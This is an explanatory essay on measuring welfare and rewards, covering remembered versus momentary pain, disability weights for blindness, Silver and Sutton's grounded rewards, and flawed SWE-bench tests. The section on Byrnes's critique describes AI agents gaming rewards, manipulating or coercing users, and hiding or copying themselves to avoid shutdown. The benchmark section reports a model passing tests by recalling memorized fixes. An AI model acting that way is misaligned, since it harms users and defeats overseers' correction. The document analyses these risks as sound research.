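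Kahneman and colleagues raised the problem of consent ten years before the trial's results appeared. They thought few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose the longer one. Normally we trust people who have tried both options over those who have only read about them. Here the experienced patients' preference comes from a faulty way of evaluating the past, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count. A developer who trains an assistant on hindsight ratings gives priority to the experienced patients' kind of judgment. If people rate a month of conversations the way they rate a medical procedure, the assistant could earn a higher score by being especially charming on the last day.

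### Adding up the moments

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. They distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in people's choices, from *experienced utility*, the moment-by-moment quality of experience summed over time. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them. An economist watching him choose would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

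To measure experienced utility, researchers record how good or bad each moment feels and add up the results:

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here *u*(*t*) is the rating at time *t*, and *v* is a rule that converts ratings into amounts that can be added. If the ratings are in equal steps, *v* can leave them unchanged, and the total for a colonoscopy is the sum of the scores.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derive the formula from three main assumptions. First, adding a neutral period leaves the total unchanged. Second, making any moment feel better never lowers the total. Third, replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total improves the whole episode, whatever comes before or after it. The formula requires a zero point, comparable intensities and equal weight for each moment. In the invented example below, one patient has ten minutes of pain at level 8 and another has 45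 minutes at level 2.

| How the ratings are added | Short, sharp pain | Long, mild pain | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 80 | 90 | Long, mild |
| Counting a rating of 1 as neutral | 70 | 45 | Short, sharp |
| Squaring each rating | 640 | 180 | Short, sharp |
| Counting the last five minutes double | 120 | 100 | Short, sharp |

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin explain the zero point on a scale of feelings by comparing feelings with temperature. If someone leaves each hand in a pail of warm water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, even if one pail is warmer. They think this neutral feeling is distinctive enough to match one person's experiences at different times, and even to support comparisons between people. This is plausible for pain, where zero means that nothing hurts, but harder to accept for a whole afternoon, in which someone might be bored, hopeful and slightly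 hungry at once.

Comparing intensities raises the problem of the reporting function again, this time for each minute's rating. Some evidence suggests that people use the pain scale in similar ways. In the first colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of their patients' discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own, which would be surprising if each patient's numbers meant something different. But Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin expect a constant scale to fail when the situations being compared differ radically, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

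They defend equal weight by arguing that nobody evaluates the total from a particular date, so no moment is closer to "now" than another. They accept that other rules are possible, and the British Treasury uses one when it discounts future wellbeing. Equal weight also means that order makes no difference. If Ruth has a lonely winter in the new city and then a happy summer, her total is the same as if the happy months had come first, provided she spends the same time at each level. The formula can include the pleasure she takes in noticing that things are improving, because she feels it at particular moments, but it can't treat an improving year as better unless that year contains more pleasure.

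### A sum and what it is for

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2010) criticises the wider proposal that economists should aim to make people happy instead of satisfying their preferences. He argues that happiness is too ambiguous an aim and that there are serious objections to equating it with welfare. He also rejects the view that welfare is the sum of momentary pleasures. The colonoscopy trial illustrates the ambiguity, because a patient reports a series of pains and later gives a milder overall verdict, and either could measure how unhappy the examination made her.

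Whether happiness is the same as welfare matters more outside the clinic. Suppose Ruth spends a month nursing her dying father. Almost every hour is sad or exhausting, so her total happiness for the month is far lower than if she had stayed home, but she would not have wanted to be anywhere else. She made a serious mistake if her welfare is that total, but she may have made none if it depends on what she cares about.

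Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin could accept much of this. They say their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", and that it doesn't cover all human outcomes. Few people would object to making that judgment about cold water, because the students had only discomfort at stake. The objection is much stronger against someone who uses the sum to evaluate a career or a marriage.

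Hausman concludes that economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction. But the cold-water experiment is a problem for that measure too, since people prefer the short episode when they see the two described side by side and the long one when they rely on memory. If only well-informed preferences count, the side-by-side choice has the better claim because it reflects duration, and it agrees with the sum. Informed preference and the sum give different answers in cases like Ruth's month with her father, where better information would not change what she wanted.

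Adding up momentary reports removes some of the judgment that goes into a patient's later rating. She doesn't have to remember the whole examination or decide how five bad minutes compare with twenty dull ones. But she still has to judge how bad each moment feels. At one report a minute, the 682 patients in the trial made roughly 18,000 of these judgments. Researchers then have to decide how to add them up, when to stop recording and whether pain is what matters. Unlike patients relying on memory, they can apply one rule to everybody, but the patients have no say in it.

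Researchers could give patients back some of that say by showing each one her own minute-by-minute record and asking her to rate the examination again. She would see how long it had lasted and could decide for herself how much the length and the ending mattered. Her new rating would be better informed than the first, but still made in hindsight.

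## Disability weights and the measurement of harm to health

A health ministry that has to choose between cataract operations and tuberculosis treatment must compare conditions across thousands of people, most of whom have never rated their own health. It can count deaths and diagnoses, but it can't tell from those counts whether a thousand blind people have lost more health than five people who died young. To make that comparison, it needs *disability weights*, numbers from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) that represent how much health each condition takes away.

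### Adding deaths to diagnoses

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a long-running project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, supplies the most widely used weights. Its unit is the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), one lost year of healthy life. For any condition in a given year,

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × years each person could still have expected to live

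years lived with disability = people with the condition × disability weight

In an invented district, 1,000 people are blind and nobody dies of blindness. Another 300 people have tuberculosis all year, and five more die of it, each losing 40 years of life. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) gives blindness a weight of 0.195 and tuberculosis a weight of 0.331. Blindness accounts for 1,000 × 0.195 = 195 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Tuberculosis accounts for 5 × 40 = 200 from the deaths, and the illness adds 300 × 0.331 = 99, for a total of 299, so tuberculosis is the bigger problem by this measure.

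An epidemiologist could visit the district to check the numbers of patients and deaths, but a visit would not show that a year of blindness takes away 0.195 of a year of health.

### Which of two people is healthier

Salomon and colleagues produced the weights for the 2010 edition by surveying 30,230 people. Interviewers questioned 13,902 adults, face to face in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and by telephone in the United States. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took a web survey.

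The main task was a *paired comparison*. The respondent heard or read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which was healthier. In the household surveys, each person got 15 pairs, which a computer picked at random from 108 conditions. The web survey covered all 220. *Does blindness count?*, by Braithwaite, Taylor and colleagues, reprints a pair from the next edition. One person is completely blind, worries, and has great difficulty going out without help. The other has constant neck and arm pain, trouble lifting things, headaches and poor sleep.

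The researchers then turned choices into distances with the formula

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(v_A − v_B)

where *v* is a condition's position on a scale of health and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If respondents split evenly, the two conditions have the same position. If 69 per cent choose A, the conditions are half a unit apart, and if 84 per cent do, they are one unit apart.

Developers use nearly the same formula to turn raters' choices into a reward model, and both methods have the same weakness. If most people picture deafness wrongly in the same way, their mistake becomes part of the disability weight.

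Paired comparisons show how far apart two conditions are, but not how far either is from death. One of the four versions of the web survey therefore asked people to compare health programmes for 30 of the conditions. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one programme saves 1,000 people from dying and another prevents 5,000 people from going blind. If someone thinks the two do equal good, they are treating blindness as 0.2 times as bad as death (1,000 / 5,000). Salomon and colleagues used such answers to place all 220 conditions between 0 and 1.

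A rather narrow group therefore determined how much illness counts relative to death. Of the web respondents, 93 per cent had higher education and 44 per cent came from the United States. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people elsewhere would make the same trade-off. A different trade-off would not change any of the paired comparisons, but it could shift money from fatal diseases to disabling ones.

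*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The researchers asked about programmes again but kept the 2010 exchange rate, because a separate analysis suggested that the answers weren't valid. They told some respondents that the conditions would last a week and others that they would last for life, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.98. This suits the DALY, which multiplies by time separately, but people who ignore duration, as many of the colonoscopy patients did, would produce the same result.

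### Blindness at 0.60 and at 0.195

In the 1990s, experts set the disability weights. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* describes how a panel first weighted six classes of disability, which it defined by how far people could work, study, have children and enjoy themselves. For the 1996 revision, ten health experts valued 483 conditions, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Blindness was weighted at 0.60 both times, but at 0.195 in the 2010 surveys.

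Braithwaite and colleagues list the studies that have estimated the weight.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Weight for blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBD, 1996 | 10 medical experts | Disability | 0.60 |
| Netherlands, 1997 | 38 medical experts | Disability | 0.43 |
| Burkina Faso, 2002 | 39 lay people, 17 health workers | Disability | 0.36 |
| Estonia, 2009 | 25 medical experts | Disability | 0.48 |
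| GBD 2010 | 30,230 members of the public | Loss of health | 0.195 |
| Four European countries, 2015 | 30,660 members of the public | Loss of health | 0.173 |
| GBD 2013 | 60,890 members of the public | Loss of health | 0.187 |

Braithwaite and colleagues think the change of question matters most. Blind people often say that they aren't sick, they just can't see. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture “Vision for the World”* attributes the drop to respondents who thought the same. This is plausible, but the surveys recorded people's choices, not their reasons. The instructions also defined the healthier person as the one with fewer physical or mental limitations, which should have counted heavily against blindness. Respondents heard that definition once, before the first pair, and may have forgotten it by the fifteenth.

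The table can't isolate the cause of the drop, because the studies with questions about health also replaced experts with the public and used a different method. In Burkina Faso, the judges were mostly lay people, and they still gave blindness a weight of 0.36 when the question was about disability. This suggests that the public's involvement doesn't explain the whole drop, though 56 people in one country are weak evidence.

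The new weight cuts the burden of blindness in the invented district from 600 DALYs, twice that of tuberculosis, to 195, which puts it second. *The economic impact of sight loss and blindness in the UK* calculates the British burden for 2013 with both sets of weights, valuing each DALY at £88,825. The older weights give 219,106 DALYs, or £19.5 billion, and the 2010 weights give 81,033, or about £7.2 billion. The change in weights lowers the estimate by about £12 billion without any change in people's sight.

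Revised weights also change how much good past work appears to have done. In *African Programme for Onchocerciasis Control 1995–2015*, a reassessment of a campaign against river blindness, the new weights lowered the estimated benefit of preventing blindness and raised that of preventing itching, even though the drug and the patients were the same.

Braithwaite and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a hospital in India whose cataract operations averted 2,599 DALYs by one calculation and 156 by another. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the survey because the lower figure uses the weight for moderately impaired sight, 0.033, and so also reflects an assumption that the patients could see much better before surgery. Replacing 0.60 with 0.195 in the higher calculation and changing nothing else would give about 845 DALYs.

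Eye specialists objected. Hugh Taylor, one of Braithwaite's co-authors, told Flinders University that giving blindness a lower weight than severe neck pain (0.221) "didn't pass the common sense test". But this appeal to common sense is also a value judgment, and someone who has had months of pain and bad sleep might find the ranking reasonable.

Salomon and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Their weights are meant to measure lost health, not lost wellbeing, so a low weight doesn't imply that going blind is a small misfortune. They suggested that this narrower question might partly explain the drop. This is a fair defence of the survey, but it doesn't solve the problem for organisations that use the weights, because they choose among programmes by counting the DALYs each one averts. A ministry that cares about blind people's lives as a whole would be relying on a measure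 that excludes much of those lives by design.

After critics complained that some descriptions left out important symptoms, the researchers rewrote 30 of them for the 2013 edition. Adding social isolation to the description of complete deafness raised its weight from 0.033 to 0.215. Mentioning incontinence helped raise the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck from 0.047 to 0.296. The researchers left the description of blindness alone, and its weight barely changed. The World Health Organization did not accept that result and proposed 0.338 instead, which would put blindness back ahead of tuberculosis in the invented district, at 338 DALYs to 299.

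### Patients and the public

People who live with a serious condition often rate their lives higher than the public expects, so the weights depend on whom researchers ask. Salomon and colleagues considered health professionals, patients and the public as possible respondents. Patients know their own condition best, but know less about the conditions they would have to compare it with, and those who have adapted might understate the health they have lost. The argument for asking the public is that in a democracy its views ought to inform public policy.

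The claim that adaptation leads people to understate the harm of a disability is contentious. A blind woman who has learned braille and can find her way with a cane is less limited than she was in her first month of blindness. Her mood may have recovered too. Dialysis has one of the heavier weights in the 2010 list, 0.573. But in a study published in 2005, the psychologist Jason Riis and colleagues asked dialysis patients to report their mood at intervals during ordinary days, and found no evidence that they were less happy than healthy people. The weight and the mood reports could both be accurate, because a patient can be happy while their kidneys are failing.

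Another explanation is that healthy people misunderstand the condition. They may imagine the day someone goes blind instead of an ordinary day ten years later. In support of this, Riis and colleagues found that healthy people failed to foresee how well dialysis patients adapt. But the public can also underestimate the harm. The sharp rise in the weight for deafness suggests that many respondents hadn't thought of isolation until the description mentioned it.

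Patients might also rate their lives highly because they have stopped expecting much. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy less than the current patients did. Since they had lived both ways, their lower rating is some evidence that current patients have lowered their standards. But Kahneman's experiments give good reason to consider that the former patients may have remembered the colostomy as worse than it was.

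These explanations can all be true of the same patient. Her new skills and better mood are reasons to trust her rating, while lowered expectations are a reason to doubt it. Because the rating is a single number, it doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Using patients' ratings could also reduce their access to treatment. Suppose blind people put the weight of blindness at 0.05. Restoring sight to 1,000 of them would then avert 50 DALYs a year instead of 195, and cataract surgery would look like poor value. High weights create a different problem if an analyst also applies them to the years that life-saving treatment adds. At 0.60, an extra year for someone who stays blind counts as 0.4 of a healthy year, so saving a sighted person looks more than twice as valuable. The experts of 1996 had to make such judgments because their method, which was heavily criticized, involved comparing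 extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who had a condition.

In *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) base weights for injuries on 29,770 injured people's answers to the EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire. The patients report their own pain and mobility, so nobody has to imagine a stranger's condition from a brief description. But someone must still decide how much pain counts relative to mobility, and the usual EQ-5D scoring takes those values from surveys of the public.

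### Kerala and Bihar

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known warning against relying on self-reported health. In *Health*, Sen (2002) contrasts an "internal" view, based on the patient's perceptions, with an "external" one, based on what doctors observe. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy rate and a life expectancy of about 74 years, but also its highest rate of self-reported illness. People in the state of Bihar had much shorter lives, little schooling and poor medical care, yet they reported far less illness, so judging by self-reports alone would have led to the conclusion that Bihar was healthier.

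Sen's explanation is that people who have rarely seen a doctor may take a treatable illness for a normal part of life. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds the same pattern year after year, with reported illness well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar. But some of the difference could be real, because a state where people live longer has more old people with chronic diseases, and more doctors to diagnose them.

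Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, tested whether deprivation hides illness by comparing people within India instead of whole states. If it did, the least educated should report the least illness. They reported more than the most educated. This is good evidence that self-reports carry real information, but it doesn't show that poor people report all their illness. If they were ill three times as often as richer people and noticed half of it, they would still report more.

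Comparisons by wealth fit Sen's account better. The richest people had 2.7 times the odds of reporting a chronic illness in Bihar and 1.6 times in Kerala. But in a poor state, diseases such as diabetes may become common among the rich first, so these comparisons don't settle the matter either.

Sen's comparison concerns whether people notice and report an illness. It is weaker evidence about how patients value a condition they know they have, such as blindness, which they can notice without a doctor. The GBD's paired comparisons also avoid part of the problem. Researchers ask a villager with low expectations of her own health to compare the health of two strangers, whom they describe much as they would to a New Yorker. Her expectations can still affect the result where patient counts rely on asking people whether they are ill.

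### New cases and old answers

Disability weights are the clearest case so far of people making a value judgment once, in advance. When a clinic records another blind patient, researchers can add 0.187 to the year's total without asking anyone how bad blindness is, whereas calculating WELLBYs requires new answers from the people affected. Nobody with an interest in the result can get the weight raised or lowered for a particular patient. People can also inspect the judgment. Taylor could look up the weight for blindness, compare it with the one for neck pain and complain, which would have been harder with weights derived from a factor analysis.

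The wording of the questions used to set disability weights, and the choice of people who answered them, affect every result later calculated from those weights. Suppose developers had trained a medical assistant to reduce DALYs. Under the older weights, preventing a year of blindness was worth ten times as much as preventing a year of acute back pain (0.60 against 0.06). Under the 2010 weights, it was worth less (0.195 against 0.269). The assistant would have learned opposite priorities from the same patients, depending on which weights the developers used, and data on how those patients fared could not have shown which priorities were right.

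The latest edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, with estimates for 2023, covers 375 diseases and injuries and uses more than 310,000 sources of data, about 30 per cent of them new. The valuations are much older. For the 2021 edition, *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* still lists the surveys from 2009 to 2013, which described health states in 35 words or fewer. *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* gives the current weight for migraine as 0.441, almost the same as the 0.433 of 2010, and raises doubts about whether such short descriptions capture what headaches do to people. Tension-type headache has a weight of only 0.037, based on a one-sentence description of moderate pain that also affects the neck, with "difficulty in daily activities". The answers a woman in Lima gave to 15 survey questions in 2010 therefore still have a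 small effect on the estimated global burden of headaches.

Her answers can stand in for other people's only to the extent that people agree. Salomon and colleagues found that each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh (0.75), and concluded that many judgments about health reflect common values. Erik Nord, cited by Braithwaite and colleagues, thought this overstated the agreement. A high correlation is easy to get when the list runs from mild anaemia to acute schizophrenia, because nearly everyone will put those two in the same order. People can still disagree widely about particular conditions. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* and found that about a quarter of the comparable weights differed from the GBD's by more than a factor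 of two.

Some countries have responded by asking their own people how bad each condition is. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, HIV under treatment has a weight of 0.106, twice the GBD's figure for 2010. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites a household survey in a poor part of Cape Town whose weights also differed significantly from the GBD's, and questions whether one set of weights can serve everywhere. Local weights would let Cape Town's residents judge how bad each condition is. But if the city then reported a higher burden than Lima, officials would have to work out how much of the difference came from illness and how much from the different opinions of it held by residents of the two cities.

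## Rewards taken from the world instead of from raters

Every disability weight began as people's answers to survey questions, whereas a heart-rate monitor gives a reading without anyone giving an opinion. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, think future AI systems should learn mainly from readings of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that an AI trained on people's opinions of its outputs will never get far beyond what those people already understand.

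### Judging the recipe or the cake

Silver and Sutton use the term *human prejudgement* for the usual kind of rating, in which an expert judges a proposal before anyone has tried it. They want to replace it with a *grounded reward*, a training signal taken from measurements of the world instead of from a person's opinion of an output.

| Goal | Prejudgement | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Better health | An expert grades the advice | Resting heart rate, sleep and activity |
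| Learning a language | An expert grades the teaching | Exam results |
| Less global warming | An expert grades a proposed experiment | Measured carbon dioxide |
| A stronger material | An expert grades a proposed experiment | Tensile strength or stiffness in a simulator |
| A better cake | An expert grades the recipe | Whether the person who ate it found it tasty |

Proponents of rewards taken from the world argue that raters mark down ideas whose merits they don't recognise, so training makes those ideas rarer, even if they would have worked well. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, was rewarded only by the results of its games, and it found strategies that changed how people play. If grandmasters had scored each move instead, training would have discouraged the moves they wrongly thought were bad.

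Systems rewarded by human raters can go beyond existing human knowledge, contrary to Silver and Sutton's conclusion, because people can recognise a good joke or a short proof that they could never have produced. These systems are instead limited by what raters can recognise. That is still a serious limit for a two-year health plan, whose merits nobody can recognise by reading it.

The limit applies more to judgments about means than to judgments about ends. Chess players can be wrong about which moves win, but they agree that the aim is to win. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people needed experiments to get past such beliefs. It is much less clear what experiment would show Ruth that friendship matters more than pay.

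The cake differs from the other examples because the measurement is someone's opinion. Silver and Sutton count such reports as grounded because the eater is part of the system's environment and is reacting to a result. They also count people's reports of how tired they are after exercise or how much a headache hurts. These ratings are made in hindsight and should be better than an expert's opinion of the recipe, but a person is still the judge. Silver and Sutton's list of more than twenty possible signals includes "likes", and a developer who used likes as the reward would have the whole rater problem again.

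### How a user would steer the system

An agent that pursued one measurement, such as profit, would be little use to someone who wanted to learn Spanish. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a way for users to choose what a system pursues:

1. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network, which serves as the reward function, receives the agent's conversations with the user and its measurements of the world. It turns them into one number, perhaps by combining heart rate, sleep and steps.
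3. The agent tries different kinds of advice and learns which ones raise the number.
4. From time to time the user reports how satisfied she is.
5. Training adjusts the reward function in the light of her reports, and the agent then pursues the revised number.

They call this *bi-level optimisation*, because one learning process runs inside another. If *w* stands for the adjustable settings of the reward function, then in symbols

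lower level: π(w) = the behaviour that earns the most reward under w

upper level: choose the w for which the user is most satisfied with π(w)

This approach is attractive because the agent can learn a lot from a little human feedback. A tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user might give one rating. The agent can also plan with a world model, like the one that simulated results for raters. Before suggesting a gym or a health podcast, it could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate, sleep and the agent's own reward.

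Someone has to make value judgments at three points in this design. Developers or the network must choose the signals, and even an apparently technical goal leaves room for choice. Silver and Sutton suggest that a search for a stronger material might use Young's modulus, which measures stiffness, but glass is stiffer than nylon and shatters more easily. Using exam results as the reward for learning Spanish adopts an exam board's view of what it means to know Spanish. Combining the signals then requires deciding how much of one is worth giving up for another. At the upper level, the user judges whether she likes the result.

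### Three fitness plans for Ruth

Suppose Ruth asks such an assistant to improve her fitness, and the reward function gives one point for each beat per minute her resting heart rate falls, two points for each extra hour of sleep a night, and one point for each extra 1,000 steps a day.

| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening walks with a neighbour she likes | 4 | 0.5 hours | 3,000 | 8 |
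| A treadmill alone in the basement | 4 | 0.5 hours | 3,000 | 8 |
| No evenings out; pacing the flat alone, then bed at nine | 7 | 1.5 hours | 6,000 | 16 |

The first two plans have identical readings on all three signals, so they would score the same under any weighting. Ruth, who misses her old friends, would probably prefer the walks. A colleague who has had enough of people by six o'clock would prefer the treadmill, and neither of them is mistaken about health.

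The third plan scores twice as high and makes Ruth's life worse. Its readings are accurate, and her heart may well be healthier, but she has given up her evenings with other people in exchange. The plan also does better on every signal, so it would win under any weights that reward lower heart rate, longer sleep and more walking.

The weights can also cause trouble. This rule treats an hour of sleep as equal to 2,000 steps, so the assistant gains a point by getting Ruth up an hour early for a 3,000-step walk. An exhausted new parent would think that a terrible trade.

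Silver and Sutton reasonably answer that Ruth's feedback can change the rule. If she reports after a month that she is lonely, and the developers had left loneliness out, the reward function can learn to subtract points for it, because it receives her conversations as well as her heart rate. This is an advantage over a disability weight, which stays the same until researchers run another survey.

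But it discovers this only if Ruth notices the loss and minds it. Alice, whose assistant soothed her into contentment with a bad diet, would have reported that all was well. Silver and Sutton acknowledge in a footnote that the user's feedback can be regarded as the agent's overall objective, with the measurements as a means of pursuing it. On that reading, the agent learns day to day mostly from heart rate and sleep, but the user's rating in hindsight determines what it should learn from them. The measurements can correct false forecasts about which advice will lower Ruth's heart rate, but not a mistaken view of how much a lower heart rate is worth.

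### The tracker on the paint shaker

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, raises a more alarming objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably be a reinforcement learning agent, but he expects their method of steering it to fail.

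His main reason is *specification gaming*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its programmers didn't want. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners earned many points by spinning in circles while on fire. If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an AI could raise its score by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. A powerful enough AI could drug the user to make her sleep longer, or force her to exercise forever and stop her from switching it off. An AI rewarded for her Spanish results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

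In Byrnes's view, adding the user's feedback doesn't solve this, because the AI could then force or manipulate her into giving good feedback. He imagines a reward function that can put any weights on a hundred signals, including her body mass index and a company's profits. If every combination of weights leads a powerful AI to behave dangerously, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help.

Silver and Sutton had addressed an older version of this worry, about a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. They said that people could modify the machine's reward function when they became concerned, before it used up the Earth's resources, but that there was "no guarantee of perfect alignment". On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human wellbeing would change course once its paperclips began to distress people. He added that he didn't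 claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there.

Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works today. Developers see an agent misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He thinks it will stop working when an AI can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because the AI could then hide what it was doing or copy itself elsewhere. Such agents also choose plans using a learned estimate of the reward, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The real reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to escape.

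More generally, outcome standards can teach a system not to repeat a mistake only if someone survives the first one. Byrnes notes that rewarding only results within the next hour would leave an agent less to gain from elaborate schemes. But it would also give up the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

Byrnes's extreme cases assume an AI that can overpower or outwit people, so they have little bearing on a present-day fitness app. The app might do something milder, such as steering Ruth towards a tracker that overcounts. Byrnes gives examples of dangerous reward functions and offers to find the flaw in any function that someone writes down, but he doesn't prove that every possible one is dangerous, and he thinks a safe one probably exists. Silver and Sutton haven't met his challenge, because they describe no experiment and write out no reward function for human wellbeing.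 Byrnes restates the worry in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), and one reason he gives is that programmers write these reward functions in code, not in natural language.

The paint shaker and Ruth's lonely evenings are different failures. Nobody thinks shaking a tracker makes a person fitter, and a better sensor would detect the shaking. In Ruth's case, a better sensor would only confirm that she was sleeping longer and walking further. To prevent the third plan, someone has to decide that company matters, and how much.

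Both researchers have since started companies to pursue the general idea. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to build a superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) reports that the company had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026, and in August a British government investor, Sovereign AI (2026), announced its backing. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, says the company plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

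### A proof that a machine can check

Grounded rewards suit discovering knowledge better than advising Ruth, because some discoveries come with a test. Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It started with about 100,000 proofs people wrote in a formal language, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks such proofs.

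The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A confident tone can't improve the score, and no mathematician has to read 100 million attempts. This nearly removes human judgment from deciding whether a proof is valid.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there is no largest prime number. The correct statement is that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. If she writes by mistake that there is *some* number *n* with a prime larger than it, the system can prove this by choosing 2 for *n* and 3 for the prime. The checker will rightly accept the proof, but she won't have learned whether there is a largest prime. People also have to decide which theorems are worth proving, because checking a proof doesn't settle that.

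### Tests that rejected correct programs

Software allows a similar check, since a developer can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems taken from faults that programmers had fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if all of them pass.

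OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original benchmark contained unfair tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 of them. The reviewers missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

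| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests demanded features that the description didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

In one problem, the description asked for a tool to read a certain kind of label in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions that used any other name. In another problem, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The description mentioned one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

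The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that were hard for a model, and an unfair test can make a problem hard. The flawed problems number 82, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. That is still a large share compared with the rise in the best score, which went from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

Unfair tests can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the published release notes. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of the original fixes. SWE-bench Verified grades finished models, but developers also use the same kind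 of test as a training reward. In training, an unfair test would teach a model to guess what the test's author had in mind.

A test, like a disability weight, fixes a judgment in advance, and other people can inspect and correct that judgment. But nobody could have found these faults from pass rates alone, because a low rate might mean the problems were hard. Engineers had to read the descriptions, the tests and the rejected solutions, and OpenAI says catching the faults took several large rounds of human review.

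Judging a test is still much easier than judging Ruth's year. Once someone points out that the description never mentioned the name "get_annotation", hardly anyone will defend the test, whatever their view of the good life. People who disagree about a software test often disagree about what the description asked for, and they can usually settle that by rereading it.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, while admitting that it wasn't perfect. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, using an automated process to flag problems likely to be faulty.

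Even a fair test can miss differences in quality. Two code repairs can pass every test although one is clear and the other is so convoluted that the next programmer will struggle to work with it. OpenAI's GDPVal, a benchmark of tasks written by experts in various fields, uses trained reviewers to grade each answer as a whole. They can mark down convoluted code, but they can also overrate an answer that only looks competent.
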